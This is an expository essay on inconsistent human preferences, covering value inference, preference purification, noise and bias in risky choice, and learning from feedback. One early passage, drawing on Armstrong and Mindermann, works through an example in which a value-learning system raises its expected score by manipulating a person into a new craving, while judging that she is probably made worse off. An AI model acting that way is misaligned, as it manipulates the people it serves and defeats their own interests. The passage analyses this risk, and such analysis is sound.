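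Armstrong and Mindermann consider several replies, one of which is to count a program's running time as well as its length. But they show how to make the three accounts run almost as fast as the policy itself. Another reply is to limit the complexity of only the values or only the planner, but the creature of habit has the simplest possible values and the other two accounts have very simple planners. Requiring values and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an account that treats the commuter as a creature of habit in some situations and a lover of driving in others could still meet this requirement.

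A more natural reply is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Two examples would be "people seldom pick the option they most dislike" and "people choose better when they aren't in a hurry".

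It may also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be romantically interested in him and want to please him by letting him win, believing from his confident play that he has the better cards. An observer who could read her reasoning could infer her motive from whether she based her calculation on the cards or on Bob's manner. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires further assumptions.

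In practice, a very weak assumption is enough to rule out the account in which the commuter hates driving and drives anyway. Choosing between the other two accounts is much harder, but the city needs to know which is right, because discouraging her from driving harms her if she loves it and may not harm her at all if she drives from habit. Asking her would help only if one assumes that she knows the answer, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their own values can shift with the order of the questions.

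The problem gets worse when the observer can also change behaviour. If an advertisement leads people to buy a product, a system that learns from purchases may infer that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system uncertain about which wants count may even do better, by its own estimate, if it replaces them. Suppose leaving a woman alone is worth 10 to her. Making her crave something easy to supply is worth 100 if the craving counts as what she wants and 5 if it doesn't, and the system gives the first case a 10% probability. The expected value of interfering is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which is more than 10, so a system that maximises expected value interferes, even though it assigns a 90% probability to making her worse off.

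### What counts as better for an inconsistent person

Economists who advise governments have to make normative assumptions of this kind, whether or not they state them. Thaler and Sunstein test nudges against people's own judgement and, where that is inconsistent, against what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. This standard works well for a commuter who misreads a timetable. It is less helpful for the student who chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, because it doesn't determine whether more thought would lead him to lower his price or change his choice.

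The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious measure, which relies on actual choices instead of imagined ones. It counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never picks the other when both are available. If the commuter never cycles when she could take the bus, the measure ranks the bus above cycling for her. If she sometimes drives and sometimes takes the bus, it does not rank them. Noise is a problem for this measure because every option in the noisy-rational model has some chance of being chosen, so a long enough record would leave nothing ranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices that rest on a mistake, such as a misread timetable, but the analyst needs a way to identify mistakes.

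In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this step. They argue that behavioural economists treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. In their view, this assumes that every person contains a rational agent trapped inside a psychological outer layer, which Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes as rational beings wrapped in a layer of irrationality. If no such agent exists, removing the errors may not uncover consistent preferences.

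In the experiment with the scream, a third group heard the sound without first considering any price and asked for 44 cents on average. Like everyone in the experiment, they had seen the range from which the computer drew its prices, 5 cents to a dollar with low prices more common. That range was also a cue, so a defender of purification could not safely treat 44 cents as the true value, free of outside influence. It isn't obvious what someone would answer with no cues at all.

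Some defenders reply that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, acknowledge that one of their critics, the philosopher Daniel Hausman, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). On the structural reading, purified preferences meet a standard that an economist applies from outside, so the defence doesn't have to assume a perfect reasoner inside the person.

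This answers the psychological objection but leaves open which consistent set of preferences to adopt. The student could become consistent either by cutting his price for the long shot below 400 points or by switching his choice to the long shot. Nine of the eleven students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed at least one answer, which suggests that most people care about consistency. But the experimenter pressed them harder the longer they resisted, so their revised answers may reflect the pressure as much as any underlying preference.

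Sugden would give up the search for hidden preferences. According to Collins, he wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to. Policy would then aim to help people get what they choose, even if their choices are inconsistent. For the commuter, that might mean running a good bus service and keeping the roads open, without deciding which she really prefers. The money pump is difficult for this approach because the student who loses 150 points has agreed to every trade.

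## How much of human inconsistency is random

Averaging a person's choices removes only random inconsistency, so anyone who wants to learn what that person values needs to know how much of the inconsistency is random. Experimenters can easily measure how often people contradict themselves, but finding out why is much harder, because slips, changes of mind, deliberate variety and stable quirks can all produce the same record of choices.

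### The same gambles four times

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, asked 166 people to choose between the gambles in each of 50 pairs, and repeated the full set until everyone had answered it four times. The gambles paid between −£1 and £5. At the end, a computer picked one choice at random and played it out for real money, so people had a reason to pick the gamble they preferred every time. They received no feedback during the task. In three of the pairs one gamble was clearly better, and the researchers excluded 11 people who failed to choose it often enough. On the other 47 pairs, the remaining 155 people made the same choice in any two rounds 80.7% of the time. The economist John Hey had earlier found 89.8% with a larger version of the set, but he compared only consecutive rounds.

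One way to read 80.7% is to suppose that everyone has a favourite in each pair and picks the other gamble by mistake with probability e. Two choices then match if both are correct or both are mistakes:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

This gives 80.7% when e is about 11%. But people's choices would also match 80.7% of the time if they always chose the same gamble in 61% of pairs and tossed a coin in the other 39%. A single choice is a fairly good guide to someone's preference in any pair in the first case, but is worthless for about two pairs in five in the second. The truth is probably somewhere between, because people were more consistent when the gambles' average payoffs were further apart, as the noisy-rational model predicts.

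Spicer and colleagues suspected that some of the scatter in people's answers came from the order of the questions, since a £3 prize may look better after a run of small ones. They alternated between two fixed orders. People gave the same answer no more often when the order was repeated than when it changed, so question order did not explain the scatter.

Two other results are hard to reconcile with the view that choices scatter independently around stable values. First, agreement between rounds fell as the gap between them grew, whereas independent noise would have kept it constant. People's values, or their ways of choosing, apparently drifted. Second, people became more consistent with practice but did not choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often. Their choices increasingly followed simple rules of thumb, so their later errors, measured against average payoff, contained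 less noise and more bias.

### Cycles in the data

People can also contradict themselves across different questions. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has cyclic preferences, which no set of fixed values could produce. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such people. He used five gambles, which ran in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He expected people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the more likely prize between the two ends of the range, where the difference in chances was obvious. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight behaved broadly as he expected.

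Because Tversky counted choices over 20 repetitions, occasional slips should have mattered little. But the totals can form a cycle even if the person never had cyclic preferences. Suppose the commuter ranks bus, car and bicycle in that order on a third of mornings. On another third her order is car, bicycle, bus, and on the rest it is bicycle, bus, car. She then prefers the bus to the car, the car to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the bus, and each of these preferences holds on two mornings in three. Her totals form a cycle, although her ranking on any one morning does not.

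There is a limit to what such mixtures can produce. An orderly ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so

P(bus over car) + P(car over bicycle) + P(bicycle over bus) ≤ 2

The commuter's total is exactly 2. If each share were 80%, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of orderly rankings could produce it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) tested inequalities of this kind in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They repeated Tversky's experiment with updated prizes and found that nearly everyone's choices satisfied the inequalities, apart from deviations small enough to arise by chance. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) had already reanalysed Tversky's original data in *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, using a corrected statistical test, and found a significant cycle in only one of his eight students.

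Passing the test is only modest evidence of orderly preferences. Anyone whose three shares all lie between a third and two thirds passes automatically, and so would someone who tossed a coin every time. The statistical tests also assume that repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful if people drift as they did in the Warwick experiment. Still, the case for widespread cyclic preferences looks weak.

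If the commuter's ranking itself changes from morning to morning, as the mixture explanation proposes, her totals show how often she holds each ranking. Averaging her choices may not recover a single underlying ranking, because she may not have one.

### Variation that has a cause

Some people vary their choices on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question several times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. Forgetting could hardly explain different answers, and tastes had no time to change, yet a large majority changed their answer at least once. Some paid a small amount to have a simulated coin choose for them.

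Paying for a coin toss is hard to reconcile with the standard theory, in which people rank gambles by expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. A coin toss between two gambles is worth the average of their values, which is never more than the better gamble is worth, so paying for the toss is a waste. Someone who pays may like the mixture itself, or may be unsure which gamble she prefers and want to hedge. Either way, the log-odds of her choices don't measure the difference in value between the gambles, as the noisy-rational model assumes. If she picks the safe gamble twice and the risky one once, an observer using that model would infer a mild preference for safety plus some noise, when she may have chosen exactly the combination she wanted. Similarly, a commuter who alternates between bus and car for variety would lose that variety if a designer made her consistent.

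Other variation looks random only when an analyst pools people's choices, as in the city where half the commuters preferred the car and half the bus. People can have lasting leanings even between options that seem identical. *Rooted in Choice*, an account of two experiments by one of the researchers who ran them, describes such leanings in a perceptual task with no feedback. Each person's leaning in one session strongly predicted their leaning in another, even 8 or 22 months later.

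The second experiment added a session in which feedback pushed people toward a particular option. The feedback still affected their choices a day later, but after a month its effect had halved and their choices had moved back toward their original leaning.

These leanings may come from chance differences in how brains are wired. Lebovich and colleagues (2019) simulated decision circuits built by identical statistical rules and found that chance differences in the connections were enough to make a circuit favour one of two equal options. The experiments can't rule out that people had learned their leanings over many years, but a single session of feedback did not replace them. The options in these tasks were practically equivalent, so the results don't show how much a leaning matters when one option is clearly better. In the noisy-rational model, a leaning would act like a small reward for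 choosing one option.

### Noise inside learning

When people learn from rewards, they sometimes pass over the option that has paid best so far. Researchers had often taken this as a sign that people were exploring, or that they chose noisily between values they had learned correctly. Findling and colleagues (2019), in *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*, argue that most such choices come from noise in the learning itself. In their model, a person who receives a reward adjusts her estimate of the option's value, but the adjustment is imprecise:

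new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate) + noise

The noise grows with the size of the surprise, and its effects last longer than those of noise in choosing. If the commuter absent-mindedly gets into her car, the mistake is over by the next morning, but if she misjudges how much better today's bus ride was than usual, the error affects her choices for days. Findling and colleagues could partly predict the size of these errors from brain activity after a reward and from how much people's pupils widened, which supports the idea that the noise arises while people learn.

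Such errors also make averaging less effective, because they carry over from one day to the next. If she updates her estimate every morning with a learning rate of 0.2, 80% of today's error remains tomorrow. Averaging her estimates from 100 mornings then reduces the scatter only about as much as averaging 11 independent estimates.

People's learning may also be consistently biased. In many experiments, they seem to learn more from outcomes that confirm their choice than from outcomes that count against it. Suppose that a bus ride is worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that the commuter's learning rate is 0.3 after a good ride and 0.1 after a bad one. Her estimate rises by 0.3 × (1 − estimate) after a good ride and falls by 0.1 × estimate after a bad one. The rises and falls balance when her estimate is 0.75, which is 50% above the true average of 0.5, and taking more rides does not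 correct the error.

But someone who repeats her choices out of habit can appear to have this bias. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran examined ten published experiments. People appeared biased in all ten when the fitted model left out habit. When the model allowed for both habit and bias, the bias shrank and remained statistically significant in six.

Researchers had regarded this second model as an adequate safeguard. Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested it in three steps.

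1. They fitted each person's choices with a model that had habit but no bias.
2. They used the result to simulate 1,001 artificial players per person, none of whom had any bias.
3. They fitted the artificial players with the model that allowed for both.

In nearly all of the ten experiments, fitting the model produced a false bias because it counted part of the habit as biased learning. This happened mainly because each person had made few choices and the standard fitting method treats habits as weak by default. Vidal-Perez and colleagues then built a test that compares the bias measured in real people with the bias that habit alone would produce. Several earlier findings failed the test, but some passed, and a real bias remained when they combined the experiments. The direction an analyst finds in people's errors can therefore depend on the model as well as on the people.

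### How noise can become bias

Noise has no direction by definition, but people may process a noisy impression in a way that pushes the final choice in one direction. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose an example in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They start from the idea that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive weights or brightness. They then consider a choice between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing.

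1. Her mind registers the logarithm of each amount plus some random error.
2. Because these impressions are unreliable, her most accurate estimate is a compromise between the impression and the amounts she usually sees. This shrinks the difference between the two logarithms by a factor w, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls as perception gets noisier. (The calculation assumes that both amounts come from the same range.)
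3. She takes the gamble if p times her estimate of X exceeds her estimate of C. With typical impressions, this happens when w × ln(X/C) is greater than ln(1/p).
4. She is therefore equally likely to accept or refuse when X/C = (1/p)^(1/w).

With perfect perception, w is 1, and she would accept an even chance of anything above $20 instead of a sure $10. If w is 0.8, the prize has to reach 10 × 2^1.25, or about $23.80. She looks averse to risk although she only wants as much money as possible on average. Her estimates have the smallest squared error that her imprecise perception allows, because she accepts a little bias in return for less variance. Averaging her choices does not remove that bias.

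Khaw, Li and Woodford gave people many such choices and found that the ratio between the two amounts determined how often they gambled, as the model implies. The usual explanation of risk aversion, that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, does not easily account for it at stakes this small, because a few dollars barely change anyone's wealth. A similar combination of noise and bias may explain why people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, attribute these reversals to noisy evaluation and a tendency to overprice.

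In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked whether mistakes could also produce the patterns behind prospect theory, the most influential psychological account of risky choice. In this theory, people take risks to win unlikely gains but play safe with likely ones, and do the opposite with losses. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

Oprea described sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 with $25 inside and ten with nothing, and asked people what each set was worth to them. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the other version, which he called a mirror, the computer would pay the average of all 100 boxes, or $22.50 for certain in this example. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at anything other than that average is making a mistake that can cost money.

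The 184 people in the main experiment valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. The pattern of taking and avoiding risks was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists call attitudes to risk consists of systematic mistakes in valuing complicated things. The resemblance was weaker, at 82% and 54%, among 113 university students who had more training and played for five times as much money.

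Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) dispute this in a comment with the same title as Oprea's paper, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity*. They point out that 75% of his participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% valued the mirror with 90 boxes of $25 below the one with 10, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

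Random guesses can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts because answers must fall within a fixed range. Suppose 60% of people value every mirror correctly and the other 40% pick an amount at random between $0 and $25.

| | Correct value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes of $25 | $2.50 | $6.50 | $2.50 |
| 90 boxes of $25 | $22.50 | $18.50 | $22.50 |

The random answers average $12.50, which is too high for the first mirror and too low for the second. On average, people seem to overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, although nobody in the example does so systematically. The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, remains correct as long as most people understand the task.

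The main dispute became whether to use the average or the median. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, shows that even among people who made no errors in the questions, the average valuation of mirrors still differs from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts. About 75% of their wrong valuations are in that direction, and their valuations of mirrors and lotteries remain strongly correlated. He adds that the questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them.

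His reply shows that the median leaves out information, but not that the errors come from anything more than guessing. In the example, 90% of random answers about the ten boxes would be too high, and 75% would be too high for a mirror with 25 boxes of $25. Random answers could therefore produce a lean of 75%. People who guess about mirrors probably guess about lotteries too, which would create a correlation even if they had no method.

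Asking people to choose between a sure amount and a gamble would avoid this problem, because random choices between two options tend toward 50% and can't produce the pattern. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with mirrors and lotteries, but Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which people treated the two very differently.

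Both sides accept that random answers can look like the patterns of prospect theory. They disagree about how much this affected earlier experiments, and the low rate of incoherent answers in those experiments favours the critics. Whatever the size of that effect, the resemblance is a problem for anyone who learns from people's average valuations.

### Professionals who judge the same case

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) collects evidence that judgements scatter widely even among trained people with a clear task. Besides the insurance underwriters, the book describes a study in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges who considered the same case differed by 3.8 years on average.

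The book divides this spread into two parts. Some judges are harsher than others across all cases, which the authors call level noise. Judges also differ in which cases they treat harshly, so one who is lenient overall may be severe toward repeat offenders. This is pattern noise. Each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and the two add up in squares:

total noise = √(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years

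Much of this variation in sentencing is random only from the defendant's point of view, because chance decides which judge he gets. A judge who is always two years harsher than her colleagues is consistent, and someone studying her alone would call her severity a bias. Such differences cancel out when averaged across judges, but not when averaged across one judge's decisions. The same is true of people's leanings between identical options.

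Judges can also vary from one day to the next because of mood, tiredness or the previous case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this occasion noise and think it is usually smaller than the differences between people. The sentencing figures include it in pattern noise, because each judge sentenced each case only once and the two can't be separated. If four judges sentenced the same defendant independently and a court averaged their answers, the standard deviation would fall from 3.4 years to 1.7. If one judge sentenced him on four separate days without remembering her earlier answers, averaging would reduce the occasion noise, but the standard deviation could not fall below the 2.4 years that come from differences in severity between judges.

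## Whether feedback makes people's choices better

Unlike a judge, who may never learn whether a sentence was too long, the commuter finds out every morning how her journey went. According to the law of effect, those results should gradually lead her to the better option. People in experiments do learn from results, but what they learn depends on which results they happen to see, and sometimes leads them away from the option that pays more on average.

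### Rare events

In most experiments on risky choice, participants know the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to rely on their own past experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations by giving 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of options that paid small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of each option. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press showed a payoff drawn at random from that option. They could press as often as they liked for free before choosing an option to play for money.

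In both problems in the table, the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure 3 points.

| Options | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |

The students who sampled chose as if rare events were rarer than they are. Neglecting rare events makes the first gamble more attractive, because its rare event is getting nothing, and the second less attractive, because its rare event is winning the prize. People who read the odds tend to make the opposite mistake, giving rare events too much weight, as prospect theory predicts.

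Experience therefore improved choices in one problem and worsened them in the other. Across all six problems in the experiment, students who read the odds picked the option with the higher average payoff 51% of the time, compared with 41% for students who sampled. This difference depends on which problems were used, because in four of the six the better option looks worse to someone who neglects rare events.

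Much of the neglect came from small samples. The median student drew only seven times from the option with a 10% chance of 32 points. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize, and the chance is higher with fewer draws. Of the 25 students who sampled this option, 18 never saw the prize. Larger samples also underrepresent the prize more often than they overrepresent it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, the prize should appear twice on average, but about 392 people will see it less often and only about 323 will see it more often.

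Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that sampling error of this kind explains the gap between experience and description. In their view, people respond sensibly to the outcomes they see, but those outcomes are an unrepresentative sample. The students' choices partly support this. When the rare event was a prize, 58% of the students who had seen it at least as often as its probability implied chose the option offering it, compared with 23% of the rest.

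Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that sampling error is not the only reason people underweight rare events. One reason to agree is that the students relied heavily on recent draws. The second half of the draws they saw predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%. Someone who relies on recent results will neglect rare events even after a very large sample, because recent results seldom include one.

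Another reason comes from an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003), who had people choose repeatedly between the same kinds of options and see the payoff each time. According to *Description- versus experience-based choice*, such experiments typically run for hundreds of trials (400, for example), so people who keep trying both options see the rare event many times. Barron and Erev's participants took the 80% chance of 4 points 63% of the time. A noisy learner without any bias would also take the better gamble more than half the time, so that figure alone is weak evidence. But Hertwig and colleagues found that the pattern across all six problems closely matched their own (a correlation of 0.93), including the problems in which neglecting rare events costs money.

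The commuter could keep making the same mistake, however much experience she gains, if she relies only on the last few mornings. Suppose the car is 5 minutes faster than the bus on nine mornings in ten, and 90 minutes slower on the tenth because of a traffic jam. The car is then 4.5 minutes slower on average. Suppose also that she knows how long both would have taken on each of the last five mornings, and chooses whichever was faster on average. She will drive whenever none of those mornings had a jam, which is 59% of the time. If she used the last 50 mornings instead, she would drive only 11% of the time.

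Frequent small losses can also put people off a better option. *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions* (2016) describes an experiment by Thaler and colleagues in which people divided their investments between a bond and a stock and saw the results on a graph after every trial. The stock's expected return was four times the bond's, but it often lost money, and people put about 60% of their investments into the bond. When the experimenters added a constant to every payoff so that nobody could lose, the stock became more popular, although the difference between the two investments had not changed.

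### The hot-stove effect

The students could press the buttons for free and always go back to an option that had disappointed them. A commuter who has had a bad bus ride may stop taking the bus, and so get no more evidence about it. Organisational researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too.

Suppose each ride on a new bus route is worth either 3 or −2 to the commuter, with equal chance, and driving is always worth 0. The bus is the better option because it is worth 0.5 on average. She keeps taking it as long as her average from it so far is zero or higher, and goes back to driving for good if that average falls below zero.

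1. Half of all commuters who follow this rule get −2 on the first morning and stop.
2. Another eighth get 3 and then −2 twice in a row, which brings their total to −1, and they stop after the third morning.
3. Later runs of bad luck drive out more people. In the end, about 75% give up the better option.

On average, they undervalue the route. After two mornings, half of them believe it is worth −2, a quarter believe it is worth 3, and a quarter, who have had one good ride and one bad one, believe it is worth 0.5. The average belief is −0.125, although the true value is 0.5. If everyone had been required to take the route twice, the average belief would have been correct.

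In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell attributes the asymmetry to people avoiding options after poor payoffs. Someone who gets −2 on the first morning underestimates the route and stops taking it, so she never discovers her mistake, whereas someone who gets 3 overestimates it but keeps taking it and finds out. Chance variation in payoffs therefore biases beliefs downward, even in people who remember every payoff accurately.

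Denrell shows that this can happen even if the learner doesn't give up the option entirely. Suppose commuters who start with a good ride take four more, and those who start with a bad one take only one more. The expected average is then 1.0 for the first group and −0.75 for the second, so the average belief is 0.125, still well below 0.5.

Three quarters of these commuters avoid a risky option that is better on average. None of them dislikes risk, though an observer could easily think they did. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, point out that people usually attribute such caution, and resistance to change, to the character of a person or an organisation. They propose the learning process as an alternative explanation.

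Forced sampling removes the problem by making people return to an option they have rejected. Experimenters can also show people what result the rejected option would have given, which researchers call full feedback. The driver would then keep seeing how the bus route performed, and her estimate would approach 0.5 without another ride. Inconsistency also helps, because a driver who still takes the bus on one morning in twenty collects about a dozen new results a year. None of these remedies will fix the estimates of someone who judges by the last five results, because most sets of five will still contain no rare event.

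### Values learned by comparison

Learners who see how every option turned out can still learn values for them that work only in the original setting. *Humans and Rats*, an account by the French neuroscience institute INCIA of a study in Nature Communications, describes an experiment in which people and rats learned by trial and error to choose within two fixed pairs of images, A or B and C or D. The people earned money and the rats earned food. The experimenters then offered new combinations, including B against C. Both species consistently preferred C, which had been the better option in its pair, even though B, the worse option in its pair, had a higher chance of a reward.

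The model that best fitted both species compares each reward with the average for its setting. Suppose, for illustration, that A pays off 90% of the time, B 60%, C 40% and D 10%. The pair A and B averages 75%, and the pair C and D averages 25%. B is therefore 15 points below its pair's average and C is 15 points above, so a learner who remembers only these differences mistakenly prefers C, although B pays off 1.5 times as often.

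The same learner makes the right choice within each pair. Feedback taught both species which image was better in the setting where they practised, and INCIA notes that judging rewards against the local average makes learning more efficient when settings vary. The drawback appears only when the choice changes. A commuter who chose between a fast train and a slightly slower tram, then moved to a town with a slow bus and an even slower one, might later remember the slow bus more fondly than the tram. An economist who inferred the tram's value from the commuter's choices in one town and the bus's value from those in the other would need to allow for this.

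### What markets teach

Many economists expect markets to correct mistakes that persist in laboratory experiments, because traders have practice and lose money when they are wrong. Some evidence supports this. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which repeated choices with feedback could eliminate preference reversals, such as choosing a safe bet but putting a higher price on a long shot. They also cite evidence that doctors take good account of how common a disease is if they have learned it from their own patients, but not if they have only read the number.

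The best-known test concerns the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. Experimenters randomly give each person either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offer to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, half of them would swap on average, but usually far fewer do. The economist John List (2003) ran similar experiments with sports-card traders. *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2009) recounts that he found no significant effect among those who made six or more trades a month, typically over several years. When he brought less experienced traders back for four weekly sessions, the effect declined but did not disappear.

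These results could mean that trading teaches people to stop overvaluing what they own, or that people who never overvalued it trade more. List later found that very active card traders were also more willing to swap mugs and chocolate, which suggests that anything they learned from trading was not just about the value of cards.

Engelmann and Hollard think people hesitate to trade because trading itself seems risky. Someone with this worry avoids the trades that would show her it was unfounded. The two economists tested the idea with 74 participants, mostly economics students, in Martinique. In each of three practice rounds, participants received one of two everyday goods, such as coffee or rice, and had five minutes to trade with each other. In some sessions they could keep what they had, while in the others they lost it unless they swapped it for the other good. Afterwards everyone received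 either a DVD or a packet of paper, and an experimenter privately offered to exchange it for the other.

After free trading, the average rate of exchange was 31.9%. After forced trading it was 46.3%, close to the 50% expected if ownership made no difference. The experimenters decided which kind of trading people did, so self-selection can't explain the gap. People in the free sessions who had traded two or three times were no more willing to swap at the end than those who had never traded (3 out of 10 in both groups). Engelmann and Hollard conclude that a free market is a poor way for people to learn to overcome their reluctance to swap. However, their sample was small, and the difference between the treatments was only marginally significant. They also acknowledge that forced trading may have led people to think the experimenter wanted them to swap.

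A much larger test comes from India, where lotteries sometimes decide which small investors receive shares in a company that is going public. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, followed 1.5 million investors who entered these lotteries. The losers got their money back and could buy the same shares once trading began. At the end of the first full month of trading, 62.4% of winners held the shares but only 1% of losers did. Six months after the lottery, the figures were 46.6% and 1.6%.

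The gap was much smaller among investors who had received shares in more than 30 earlier offerings. Winners in this group still held 27% of their allotments after the first month, compared with 7% for losers, and 20 percentage points is a large gap for people with so much practice. The lottery randomised who received shares but not who had experience, so it can't show whether experience narrowed the gap. The gap stayed at about 30% even among investors who made more than 30 trades a month, which is hard to explain by a general fear of trading.

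People can also draw false lessons from market results. In *Learning from Noise* (2020), Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai report that investors who won new shares in a lottery went on to trade their other shares more than losers did if the new shares rose in value, and less if they fell. This pattern fits best with investors treating a random win as evidence of their own ability. Investors who had received shares several times before reacted less, either because they had learned better or because the people who stay in the market differ from those who leave.

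### Feedback from other people

A manager, teacher or computer program can also tell people how well they are doing. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, published in 1996, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 estimates of how such feedback affects performance. On average, it raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But performance fell in more than a third of cases.

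Kluger and DeNisi found that sampling error could not account for the falls in performance. If the effects followed a bell curve around the average of 0.41, a third of them could lie below zero only if their standard deviation were about 0.95, more than twice the average. A manager who knows only the average therefore knows little about what feedback will do in her own office. The difference between praise and criticism does not explain the variation. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that news of success and news of failure differ in their average effect. They theorize that feedback helps less when it draws people's attention away from the task and toward themselves.

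CEBMa, a centre that reviews research for managers, reports a larger average effect of 0.73 from education researcher John Hattie's review of 23 meta-analyses. It also notes that several meta-analyses found highly variable effects. The average effect is positive in both bodies of research, but neither supports the assumption that more feedback is always better.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, in which feedback accurately shows people how their judgements turn out, from wicked ones, in which feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. Every new case seemed to confirm his skill. He had plenty of feedback,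 but it was misleading because his examinations affected whether patients became ill.

Feedback is most likely to help when it depends almost entirely on the action that someone is trying to judge. The doctor could have discovered his mistake by leaving some patients unexamined and comparing how many in each group fell ill. An investor has a harder task, because the shares she picks may rise through skill, luck or a rising market, and she cannot replay the month with a different choice.

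Feedback should also arrive promptly. The commuter knows by nine o'clock whether the bus was late. If walking to the stop improves her health, she may not notice for years, and by then her diet, job and age will have changed too.

People need more feedback when it is noisy, especially to detect small differences. They can learn quickly to avoid large mistakes but may never notice small ones. Suppose a commuter's journey times by bus and by car both have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the bus is 20 minutes faster on average. Two journeys by each are enough to make the difference twice its standard error, a common standard for telling a real difference from chance. If the bus is only 2 minutes faster, she needs about 200 journeys by each, which would take well over a year of working days. Her timetable or the roads may have changed by then.

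Even prompt and frequent feedback can mislead if it is unrepresentative, for example if it leaves out rare traffic jams or an option that a traveller no longer tries. A phone app that showed a year of door-to-door times for both the bus and the car would fill both gaps in her information about speed, but she would still have to take the bus to find out whether she likes it.

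## What happened when experimenters steered people with rewards

Someone who controls which results the commuter sees could mislead her about her options, and several research teams have tried this on volunteers. Other researchers have used payments, fines and reminders on patients, gym members and parents. All these interventions are best judged separately on whether people's behaviour changed, whether the change lasted and whether the people were better off, because an intervention that succeeds on one of these measures often fails on another.

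### The Choice Engineering Competition

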